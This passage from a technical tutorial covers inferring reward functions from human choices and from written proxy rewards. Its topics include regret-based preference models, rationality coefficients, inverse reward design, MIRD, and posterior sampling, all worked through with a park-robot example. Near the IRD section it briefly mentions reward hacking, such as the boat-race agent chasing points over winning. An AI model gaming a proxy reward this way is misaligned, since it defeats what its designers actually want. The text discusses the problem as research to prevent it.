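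Better predictions of choices don't guarantee better inference from them. In simulations with known rewards, each model inferred the reward best when it had also generated the demonstrations, so whether LESS improves inference depends on how people actually choose. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The learner approximated the sum over all possible arm motions with random samples. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model across different samples of up to 100 motions, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann posteriors were more consistent. The experiment had no known true reward, so it could not measure how accurate either model's inferences were.

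Near copies of an option can change the inferred reward even when every question has only two options, as in the comparisons that developers use to tune language models. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard way of fitting one reward to such comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so adding near copies can change the ranking. Suppose people prefer answer X to Y 80% of the time, prefer Z to X 60% of the time, and are evenly split between Y and Z. X's average win rate is 60% and Z's is 55%. If we add two near copies of Z, X falls to 50% and Z to 52.5%, so Z overtakes X. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble many others, and prove that near copies then have little effect. They also tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human judges,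 and found that near copies affected it much less than they affected the standard fit.

### Summed reward or regret

Paths A and B both lead from the gate to the kiosk, so comparing their total rewards makes sense. Many systems instead show people short clips that start and stop partway through a task. Suppose the robot is on a paved path 4 steps from the kiosk. One clip shows it taking 2 steps towards the kiosk, and another shows it taking 2 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual likelihood gives each a probability of 1/2, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

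Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which measures how much reward the decisions in a clip give up relative to the best possible decisions:

regret(ξ) = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

The sum runs over the states s and actions a in the clip, and V\*(s) is the highest Q-value available in s. The likelihood keeps its exponential form, but the clip with lower regret is now the more probable choice. Without chance or discounting, the intermediate values cancel and we get

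regret(ξ) = V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end))

In the example, V\*(start) is −4. The first clip ends 2 steps from the kiosk, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends 6 steps away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. At β = 1, the person picks the first clip with probability 0.982. Complete paths such as A and B begin at the same place and end at the kiosk, so their start and end values cancel and both models give the same probabilities.

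Knox and colleagues compared the models on 1,812 choices by 50 people. Each person learned a delivery game in which a van earned 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and paid a small cost for each move, then chose between pairs of short clips. The prediction error (the average negative log probability of the choices people made) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The gain is modest, as these errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the observed choices. But when data were scarce, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted with the summed-reward model. With large sets of choices, both models reached near-optimal driving.

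Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited choices made according to regret always determine which policies are optimal, while choices made according to summed reward sometimes don't. For example, if we add 2 to the reward for every step, so that each paved step is worth +1 instead of −1, the summed rewards of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, and the choice probabilities under the summed-reward model stay the same. But the robot's best behaviour changes, because it now gets more reward by walking around forever than by reaching the kiosk. We can distinguish these two rewards from choices made according to regret.

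However, the regret model requires the learner to plan for each candidate reward to find V\* and Q\*, and to assume that the person knows the best decisions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object to this assumption in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, so they prefer clips in which it goes left. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the true map concludes that there is something valuable on the left.

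Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus V(end), where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits V and the reward together, so a mistaken belief about the left side changes the learned V rather than the learned reward. The same method works if people compare only summed rewards, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere. In a simulation, the method recovered the same reward from two people with different beliefs about the grid, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because V then cancels.

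A person's judgement can also depend on how capable they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a less skilled driver may go over the edge. The paper therefore replaces the optimal values in the regret formula with the values the person expects the agent to achieve. In its human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. *SP3O* (2026) also relaxes the regret model, by assuming only that the person understands what happens under the policy they are evaluating.

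A designer can also try to make people fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), one group saw each clip's summed reward, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither, with about 40 people in each group. People who saw a number made choices more consistent with it, although nobody had told them to use it. Showing these numbers is impractical in real use because calculating them requires the reward the learner is trying to find. Teaching people to calculate the numbers themselves also had an effect, but only the training in summed reward carried over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret had tired people out.

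These disagreements matter less for most current training of language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that each comparison there concerns a single decision and the models of human choice mostly coincide. For robots, the simplest solution is to compare complete trajectories with the same start and end. When only short clips are practical, regret has the best support from human data, as long as people understand the task well enough to recognize good decisions.

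### How reliably the person chooses

Suppose a person with w = 2 picks path A only 70% of the time. Path A is better by 2, so their β is ln(0.7/0.3)/2, or about 0.42. The robot assumes β = 1, so it expects 88% of choices to be A if w = 2 and 50% if w = 1. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of w = 2 against w = 1 by 1.76, and each choice of B multiplies them by 0.24. After 200 typical choices, 140 of A and 60 of B, the robot favours w = 1 over w = 2 by about 860 to 1.

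The robot has mistaken the person's unreliability for near-indifference between the paths. More data makes the error worse, and after 400 typical choices the odds in favor of w = 1 are about 740,000 to 1. If w could take any value, the robot would settle on 1.42, because the choices determine only the product β(2w − 2).

The robot can avoid the error by first estimating β from choices between paved paths, where it already knows which path is better. If the person picks a 4-step path over a 6-step one in 70 of 100 trials, the estimate of β is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.11. With this β, the same 200 choices between A and B favour w = 2 over w = 1 by about 14 million to 1. The estimate doesn't have to be precise here, since any β below about 0.9 would favour w = 2. But the method assumes that people judge grass as reliably as they judge distance, and if they don't, each feature may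 need its own β.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fit a separate β to each type of feedback, because a demonstration can be much harder to give than a comparison. They ask people to give feedback as if they had a known reward, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. In simulations on small grids, they used 20 pieces of this feedback to fit β, then 5 more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward. For very noisy simulated people, the fitted β led to much better rewards than a default β of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

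The default did the most damage when it was too high, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. Whenever the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They also argue that a low β is safe for someone who never makes mistakes, because the true reward still maximizes the likelihood, but their proof leaves out the likelihood's denominator. The claim fails in the park example if we add w = 3 to the list. A person with w = 2 who never errs always picks A. At β = 1, w = 3 gives each such choice a probability of 0.982, while w = 2 gives it only 0.881, so the learner moves towards w = 3. A β that is too low therefore makes the learner overestimate how strongly the person feels.

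People's mistakes often follow a pattern, but the Boltzmann model treats them as noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued later rewards, people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance. Fitting the rationality coefficient β improved the inferred rewards for the first two groups but not for the third. Even for the first two, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

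In a test of the method, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. The fitted β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where people were already nearly perfect. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low, even if the person was equally reliable at both. A robot with the wrong β may therefore request the less informative type. The main practical limitation is that people have to adopt someone else's reward during calibration, which is easier in a grid game than in most real tasks.

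Reliability can also vary from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for answers that seem to reflect a cognitive bias. For example, many people who read a description of a politically active woman named Linda say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that bias influenced the chosen answer, and the learner sets

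β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The estimate depends on the answer and not only on the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda question keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two datasets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30. They reduced each question to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to tune a language model. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the sound answer.

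| Model | CogBias | BRU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned with a fixed β | about 1.8% | about 9–10% |
| Tuned with β adjusted for each answer | 67.6% | 49.2% |

On CogBias, the original model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time, so tuning with the adjusted β improved on the original model. On BRU, the gain over the original model was 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

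With three biased preferences for every sound one, a reward fitted to a single pair favours the sound answer only if each biased preference has a β less than a third of the sound one's. The language model that judges the answers therefore has to recognize the sound answer well enough to outweigh a three-to-one majority. Consistent with this, for the 21 biases in CogBias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the adjusted β raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the 4 biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

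The adjusted formula is also no longer a proper choice model, because the two possible answers to a question can have different values of β, so their probabilities may not add up to 1. In the park with w = 2, if a choice of A gets β = 1 and a choice of B gets β = 0.1, their probabilities are 0.881 and 0.450, which add up to 1.33. The method can be used to weight evidence, but putting these numbers into Bayes' rule doesn't give a true posterior.

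The simulated preferences also make the task easier than it would be with real people. Every question in the experiment has a sound answer, and preferring the other answer is by construction a mistake. A real person who picks the answer the judge dislikes may simply want something different. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have documented well.

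## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

People also express what they want when they program a robot. Suppose an engineer, Alice, writes "minus the steps, minus 3 times the grass cells" as the reward for the park robot. Inverse reward design (IRD) uses her formula to update the probabilities of w = 0, 1 and 2, much as if she had pointed to path A on a map, whereas most systems would treat 3 as the final value of w. Her formula is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the one that expresses what she wants.

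### The design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues formalized in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true reward
- a training environment, which is an MDP without its reward function
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent receives a particular proxy

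The designer has to choose a proxy reward that leads the agent to earn a high true reward in the training environment. In the inverse problem, the learner knows the training environment, the proxies the designer could choose from, and how the agent behaves under each one. It sees which proxy the designer chose and has to infer which reward, from a space of possible true rewards, she had in mind.

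A proxy can differ from the true reward because the agent is limited or because the designer is. Singh and colleagues studied limited agents, which may do better with a different reward than with the true one. For example, a robot that plans only two steps ahead may never reach the kiosk unless Alice adds small rewards along the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more interested in designers who forget things and make mistakes. IRD can handle both cases, because its agent model describes what the robot will do with a proxy, and the rationality coefficient β describes how reliably Alice picks a good one.

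The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores higher under the true reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that this is plausible because designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error. Designers check what the agent does and adjust the reward, so the final version probably works in the places where they checked it.

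Under this assumption, the numbers in a proxy affect what the learner infers only through the behaviour they produce. The robot takes path A whether Alice writes 2, 3 or 4 for grass, so the learner infers the same thing from each. This makes sense if she adjusted the number until the route looked right. If she instead thought hard about the trade-off and meant exactly 3, the learner discards useful information unless someone builds it into the prior. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what prior to use, and accepted that no single prior would suit every case.

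Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to the way people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and the IRD learner likewise considers the other rewards Alice could have written.

### The likelihood of a proxy

Let u be the proxy's weights and w a candidate for the true weights. The learner computes the likelihood of u in four steps.

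1. It plans in the training environment as if u were the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(u·φ(ξ)), so it usually finds a good path but not always the best one.
2. It averages the features of the resulting trajectories. Call this average F(u).
3. It scores the average under the candidate, which gives w·F(u). This is the true reward Alice could expect from the proxy if w were correct.
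4. It compares this score with the scores of all the proxies she could have written:

P(u | w) = exp(βw·F(u)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(βw·F(u′))

The sum runs over every available proxy u′, and becomes an integral if the weights can take any value. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and normalizing over w gives the posterior.

Assume for now that Alice could write only two proxies for the park, one with a grass penalty of 0 and one with a penalty of 3, and that the robot always follows the best path under its proxy. A penalty of 0 leads to path B, with features (4, 2), and a penalty of 3 leads to path A, with features (6, 0). Alice writes 3. At β = 1, the likelihood is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4 − 2w)), the same as if she had chosen A over B on a map. The posterior probabilities are therefore also the same: 0.079, 0.333 and 0.587 for w = 0, 1 and 2.

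The noisier agent in step 1 weakens the evidence slightly. It takes path A with probability 0.982 when the penalty is 3, and with probability 0.119 when the penalty is 0. The agent's average behaviour is therefore more similar under the two proxies, so Alice has less reason to prefer one to the other. The posterior probabilities become 0.101, 0.333 and 0.566.

The assumed set of proxies has a larger effect. If Alice could have written a penalty of 0, 2, 3 or 4, three of the four proxies lead to path A. The likelihood of the proxy she wrote is then exp(−6) / (3 exp(−6) + exp(−4 − 2w)). The table shows the posterior for this and other sets, assuming the robot plans perfectly and β = 1.

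| Available proxies that lead to A | Available proxies that lead to B | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.376 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If most of the available proxies lead to A, Alice could easily have chosen one of them without caring much about the grass. Her choice is stronger evidence of what she values if only one proxy leads there. In the last row, every proxy produces the same route, as in a fully paved square, so the learner learns nothing from her choice.

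This is the problem of near copies from the previous section, but it is harder to fix here because nobody shows Alice a list of proxies. Even the apparently neutral assumption that she could equally well have written any penalty in a range makes the result depend on the range. If the range is 0 to 2, half the proxies lead to A and the first row applies. If it extends to 4, three quarters of them lead to A and the second row applies. The learner cannot determine which range is right from what Alice wrote.

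### Two approximations

With four proxies, the learner can calculate Z(w) exactly. A reward with ten weights has far too many possible proxies to sum over, and each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Many sampling methods avoid computing the denominator of Bayes' rule by comparing two values of w at a time, so that it cancels. Z(w) doesn't cancel because it depends on w, so the learner can't leave it out, as with demonstrations. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable because both Z(w) and the denominator of Bayes' rule are too hard to compute. The two are easy to confuse. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the sum over proxies should have been a sum over true rewards, and did not object again after the authors clarified it.

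Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first estimates Z(w) from a sample. The learner draws N proxies at random, plans with each one in the training environment and records its average features F(u₁), F(u₂) and so on. These features don't depend on w, so the learner can reuse them for every candidate. It then plans with the candidate w itself and adds the result to the sum:

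Ẑ(w) = exp(βw·F(w)) + Σ exp(βw·F(uᵢ))

The first term should have the same form as the others, but it varies between published copies of the paper. The proceedings version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leaves out β, which matters unless β is 1. Another copy also leaves out the exponential, which can't be right, because for w = 2 in the park the term would be −6, making the estimated constant and the probabilities negative.

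Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included this term because it helped in practice, and the park example suggests a reason. Suppose the learner draws three proxies that all happen to lead to path A. Without the extra term, the observed proxy has an estimated likelihood of 1/3 for every w, so the observation doesn't change the learner's beliefs about w. With the term, the sum for w = 0 includes path B, which is much better for someone who doesn't mind the grass. The likelihood of a proxy that leads to A then falls to 0.096 for w = 0, compared with 0.25 for w = 1 and w = 2. At w = 1 the paths tie, so the extra term is the same for either path. The posterior probabilities for w = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.161, 0.419 and 0.419. The learner still can't distinguish w = 1 from w = 2, because its sample contains no proxy that leads to B, but it now has evidence against w = 0.

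The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

The expression in brackets is the normalizing constant of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. The learner plans with the proxy, records the average features, and infers the reward as if it had observed β demonstrations with those features. β is larger when the learner assumes that Alice is a more reliable designer.

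At β = 1, the second approximation gives the same posterior in the park as the two-proxy calculation. At β = 2, the imagined demonstrations have the same effect as two choices of path A and give posterior probabilities of 0.014, 0.240 and 0.746, while the two-proxy calculation gives 0.012, 0.333 and 0.655. The difference comes from w = 1, where both paths are equally good. A very reliable designer with w = 1 would still pick each proxy half the time, so her choice is no evidence against w = 1. Two demonstrations of A are evidence against it, because someone with w = 1 would choose A both times with a probability of only 1/4.

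With the second approximation, the learner also doesn't need to guess which proxies Alice could have written. Its inference depends instead on which trajectories exist in the training environment, so a map with ten versions of path B will make the learner overconfident, just as it does with demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to a feature of every trajectory changes neither the exact IRD posterior nor the second approximation. Suppose the gate stands on grass, and an engineer starts counting that cell. Path A now has one grass cell and path B has three. Every trajectory loses w, so the best path under any proxy stays the same. The numerator of the likelihood and every term in Z(w) gain a factor of exp(−βw), which cancels. In the second approximation, the sum over trajectories gains a factor of exp(−w), which the power β turns into exp(−βw), so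 it cancels as well. A learner that used only the numerator would instead conclude from path A's one grass cell that Alice probably doesn't mind grass, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### What the training environment leaves open

Some weights have no effect on behaviour in the training environment, so the proxy provides no evidence about them. Suppose Alice's park has no flower beds, but the robot may later work in one that has them. Let v be the true penalty for each flower-bed cell, either 0 or 5 with equal prior probability, independently of w. No trajectory in Alice's park crosses a flower bed, so v is multiplied by zero in every term of the likelihood, and the two values remain equally probable.

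If Alice's program contains "minus 0 times the flower beds", a robot that takes the proxy literally will walk through them whenever this saves a step. A robot that uses IRD accounts for the fact that any other number would have led to the same routes in Alice's park, so it doesn't treat the 0 as evidence that she is indifferent to flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same reasoning in their tests with lava, where a cautious planner can avoid terrain that the designer never considered.

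The prior can still connect the weights for known and unknown terrain. If people who spare the grass usually spare flowers too, evidence about w is also evidence about v. For example, suppose the prior probability that v = 5 is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 when w is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. After Alice writes a proxy that leads to path A, the probability that v = 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.65, although the robot has never seen a flower bed.

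IRD can also leave the relative weights of two features undetermined when the features always have the same value in training. Suppose the robot has two grass sensors, with weights w₁ and w₂. In Alice's park both sensors detect the same grass cells, so a route with n grass cells loses (w₁ + w₂)n. Only the sum affects behaviour, so any two pairs of weights with the same sum have the same likelihood.

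Each weight is either 0 or 1, and all four pairs are equally probable beforehand. Alice puts the entire penalty on sensor 2, and the robot takes path A. The probability that both weights are 0 falls from 0.25 to 0.06, and the probability that both are 1 rises to 0.44. The remaining 0.5 is still split equally between the two pairs in which only one sensor matters, although Alice used only sensor 2.

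The difference matters in a park with dry grass that only sensor 1 recognizes. A robot that followed the proxy literally would treat dry grass as pavement. The robot that uses IRD assigns a probability of 0.69 to a penalty for crossing it. Reward hacking often has a similar structure. In the boat race, the designer probably assumed that points and winning went together, and IRD would give the agent a reason to doubt that points were what the designer wanted.

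None of this helps if the features can't express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. A linear reward over colours is unlikely to match what anyone wants from a robot, so the posterior will spread over rewards that are all wrong.

### One proxy for each environment

Collecting proxies from several environments can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Designers already test in several environments, but they usually look for a single reward that works in all of them, and changing a weight to fix the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then infer one true reward from all of them. They assume that each proxy depends only on the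 true reward and its own environment, so the likelihoods multiply as they do for other independent choices. They use the sampling approximation for Z(w), with proxy weights drawn between 0 and 1, and assume that the robot follows the best trajectory under each proxy.

Suppose Alice also programs the robot for a second park, where the paved path takes 5 steps and the grassy path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 grass cells. In the first park she writes a grass penalty of 0, which leads to path B. In the second she writes 3, which leads to the paved path. Although the penalties differ, someone willing to walk between half a step and one step further to avoid each grass cell would want both of these routes. If each path in each park has one available proxy that leads to it, the posterior probabilities of the three candidates at β = 1 are 0.331, 0.511 and 0.159, so w = 1 is the most probable.

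Averaging the two penalties works less well. The average penalty of 1.5 would send the robot along path A in the first park, where Alice's program led to path B. The average is also arbitrary, because she could have written 30 for the second park and seen the same behaviour. IRD avoids both problems by using the routes as evidence.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two studies with people recruited online. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the weights for different types of terrain in five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone designed both a single reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each one. To make the results measurable, Ratner and colleagues chose a hidden true reward, showed people the trajectory it produced and asked them to find weights that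 reproduced that trajectory. They then measured the robot's regret in new environments.

Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, averaged over the two studies. People also found it easier. In the grid worlds, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

To test whether the Bayesian inference alone explained the improvement, Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single reward that people had designed for all the environments. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but designing a separate reward for each environment still did significantly better, so both the inference and the division of work seem to help.

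Three follow-up studies in grid worlds showed when the method is most useful. The gains were smaller over this wider range of tasks, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

- **Terrain types per environment.** Separate design worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five types. With only two types, both methods were easy. With all five, each environment required people to balance everything at once, so dividing up the work saved little.
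- **Number of environments.** Separate design led to lower regret with three, five, seven and nine environments, but the time it saved was clear only with five.
- **Difficulty.** People took longer in environments where few rewards produced the desired route. Regret was lower after these environments, because a reward that works in a demanding environment is more likely to be close to the true one.

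The last result is consistent with the earlier table. When almost any proxy works in an environment, writing one is easy, but the choice of proxy provides little evidence about w. The best training environments for IRD are therefore simple enough for the designer to write a good proxy but still involve a trade-off that matters.

The main weakness of these studies is that people copied a trajectory they could see. Real designers also have to decide what they want the robot to do, and may change their minds. The independence assumption may also fail if Alice starts each new program by copying the last one, since an early mistake can then affect all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their model of the designer, which treats errors as unrelated slips. If Alice always overlooks the same problem, collecting more proxies will make the learner more confident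 in her mistake.

### When proxies conflict

Multiplying likelihoods worked in the two parks because a single value of w could explain both proxies. It can fail badly when the proxies support incompatible rewards. Suppose two engineers write proxies for the original park, one leading to path A and the other to path B, and the robot treats both engineers as very reliable, with β = 5. If w is 0 or 2, one of the engineers has made a mistake that is almost impossible under the model. If w is 1, each proxy has a likelihood of 0.5. The posterior probability of w = 1 is therefore more than 0.999.

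This would be reasonable if both engineers were that reliable. But if one of them forgot about the grass, the robot is almost certain of a compromise that neither proxy supports on its own. At β = 1, the same two proxies give w = 1 a probability of only 0.543, so the false certainty comes from overestimating the engineers' reliability.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues study this problem for two conflicting rewards, which may also come from different kinds of evidence. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she says so to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and gives in to temptation. One source must be misleading, but the robot doesn't know which, so the researchers want it to become less certain.

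Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce. To draw one possible true reward, the learner

1. picks a random fraction b between 0 and 1
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each of which comes from the first reward with probability b and otherwise from the second
3. finds the single reward that best explains the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning

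Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards. It isn't an ordinary Bayesian posterior, because the learner never multiplies the likelihoods of the two sources.

In the example of the two engineers, the fitted model uses β = 1 and w can take any value. A fraction of b = 0.5 produces equal numbers of A and B trajectories, and the reward that explains them has w = 1. If b is 0.9, nine tenths of the trajectories follow path A and the fitted w is 2.10. If b is 0.1, the fitted w is −0.10. Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw b from a distribution that favours the extremes, so with many trajectories per set, about 41% of the sampled values of w are below −0.10 or above 2.10. The robot therefore takes seriously the possibility that either engineer was right.

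Inverse reinforcement learning of this kind finds a reward whose average features match the trajectories it receives. Every reward that MIRD draws therefore produces a mixture of the two original behaviours, if the agent plans with the same amount of noise as in the simulations. If both original rewards lead to the same amount of some feature, so does every reward in the distribution. For example, if both engineers' robots reach the kiosk, the combined robot will too. The expected true reward also can't be lower than that of the worse original, because it is a weighted average of the two originals' true rewards. These guarantees apply only in the environment where the learner simulated the behaviour.

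The drawback is that MIRD gives no weight to behaviour outside this mixture. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward values cake at 3 and the other values toast at 3. Both value pasta at only 1, so neither leads the robot to make it. MIRD therefore treats making dough as safe, and a planner that tries to preserve its options makes dough.

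But both high numbers could be mistakes. If cake and toast are really worth nothing, the robot should have kept the flour for pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") allows for this by taking each weight separately from either source, so the possible rewards include one with 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. With MIRD-IF, the same planner keeps the flour. Which robot behaved better depends on whether the two rewards can be trusted where they agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the result, and MIRD-IF when it is more important not to rule out the true reward.

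They also tested a simpler approach that treats each written number as the true number plus random noise. It failed even when both rewards led the robot to make cake, one with a value of 1 for cake and the other with about 0.1. The noise model estimated the true value at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a probability of about 22% that cake is undesirable, so the cautious planner made none. The methods based on behaviour all made cake, because both rewards clearly favoured it.

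The evidence for MIRD comes from a single small simulated environment. In some runs MIRD and MIRD-IF made the robot do nothing, because the fitted rewards occasionally gave dough a negative value. The method is also slow, since every sample requires a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that this could require too much computation in realistic environments. When proxies conflict, a designer who can still ask the engineers should probably do so.

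### Recent work

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to use IRD's inference, although some cite it. The amount of computation it requires is a likely reason, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already described the repeated planning as a bottleneck in their small grids. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes IRD as earlier work but instead trains the agent against a whole set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This protects against errors in the proxy without inferring which true reward is most probable. Like IRD, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as a random quantity that the agent doesn't know and the proxy as depending randomly on it, but the agent in its theory still optimizes the proxy.

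Much of the recent work is about designing rewards, not the inverse problem. In *RDA* (2026), for example, a person gives an instruction as text or video, and the system searches for a reward function that will train an agent to follow it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the abbreviation "IRD" in a second sense, for methods that improve rewards by trial and error, often with a language model. The model proposes candidate rewards, usually as Python functions, and the system trains agents with some of them and keeps the best candidates.

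Rewards produced this way fit the assumption behind inverse reward design well, because the system keeps them for the behaviour they produced in training. The learner would also have a record of the rejected candidates, so it wouldn't have to guess which other proxies were available. But the selection shows what a person wants only if the score used to compare the agents reflects what that person wants. If a benchmark score leaves out flower beds, the selected reward provides no evidence about them, however many candidates the system tried.

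## Computing the posterior for a few reward weights

So far w could only be 0, 1 or 2, and the learner could apply Bayes' rule to each value. A real penalty for grass might be 1.3 or 2.75, and most rewards have several unknown weights. The posterior is then a density over a continuous range, and its normalizing constant is an integral that rarely has an exact formula. The best way to approximate the posterior depends mainly on how many weights there are and how long it takes to compute the likelihood for one candidate set of weights.

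### A grid of candidate values

With one or two weights, the learner can use a longer list of candidate values. Suppose the prior on w is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which allows negative values for people who like crossing grass. The person picks path A once, and β = 1. The learner takes the 81 values from −3 to 5 in steps of 0.1, multiplies the prior density at each by the probability of choosing A, and divides each product by the sum of all 81. The posterior has a mean of 1.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80.

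A grid works for a posterior of any shape, but its size grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 20 values per weight, three weights need 8,000 combinations and ten weights need about 10 trillion, nearly all of which have negligible probability. With more than three or four weights, grids are mostly useful for checking faster methods on small problems.

### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

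Sampling avoids this growth by concentrating on the probable weights. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is the simplest version of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move randomly through the possible values and sample each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start at any w with a positive prior probability.
2. Propose a nearby value w′, using a rule that is equally likely to propose the reverse move.
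3. Divide the prior times the likelihood at w′ by the prior times the likelihood at w.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current value, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in step 3, so the learner doesn't need to compute it. The likelihood's denominator doesn't cancel, so for inverse reward design the learner must approximate this denominator, Z(w), before it can sample. If the proposal rule favours some directions, the learner also multiplies the ratio by a correction.

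This example uses the original three-value prior after one choice of A at β = 1. The likelihoods are 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881 for w = 0, 1 and 2. A proposed move from 1 to 2 is always accepted. A move from 2 to 1 is accepted with probability 0.5/0.881 = 0.57, and a move from 1 to 0 with probability 0.119/0.5 = 0.24. The table shows six steps, where each proposal is randomly one higher or one lower than the current value.

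| Step | Current w | Proposed w | Probability of moving | Random number from 0 to 1 | Recorded w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | not needed | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | not needed | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | not needed | 2 |

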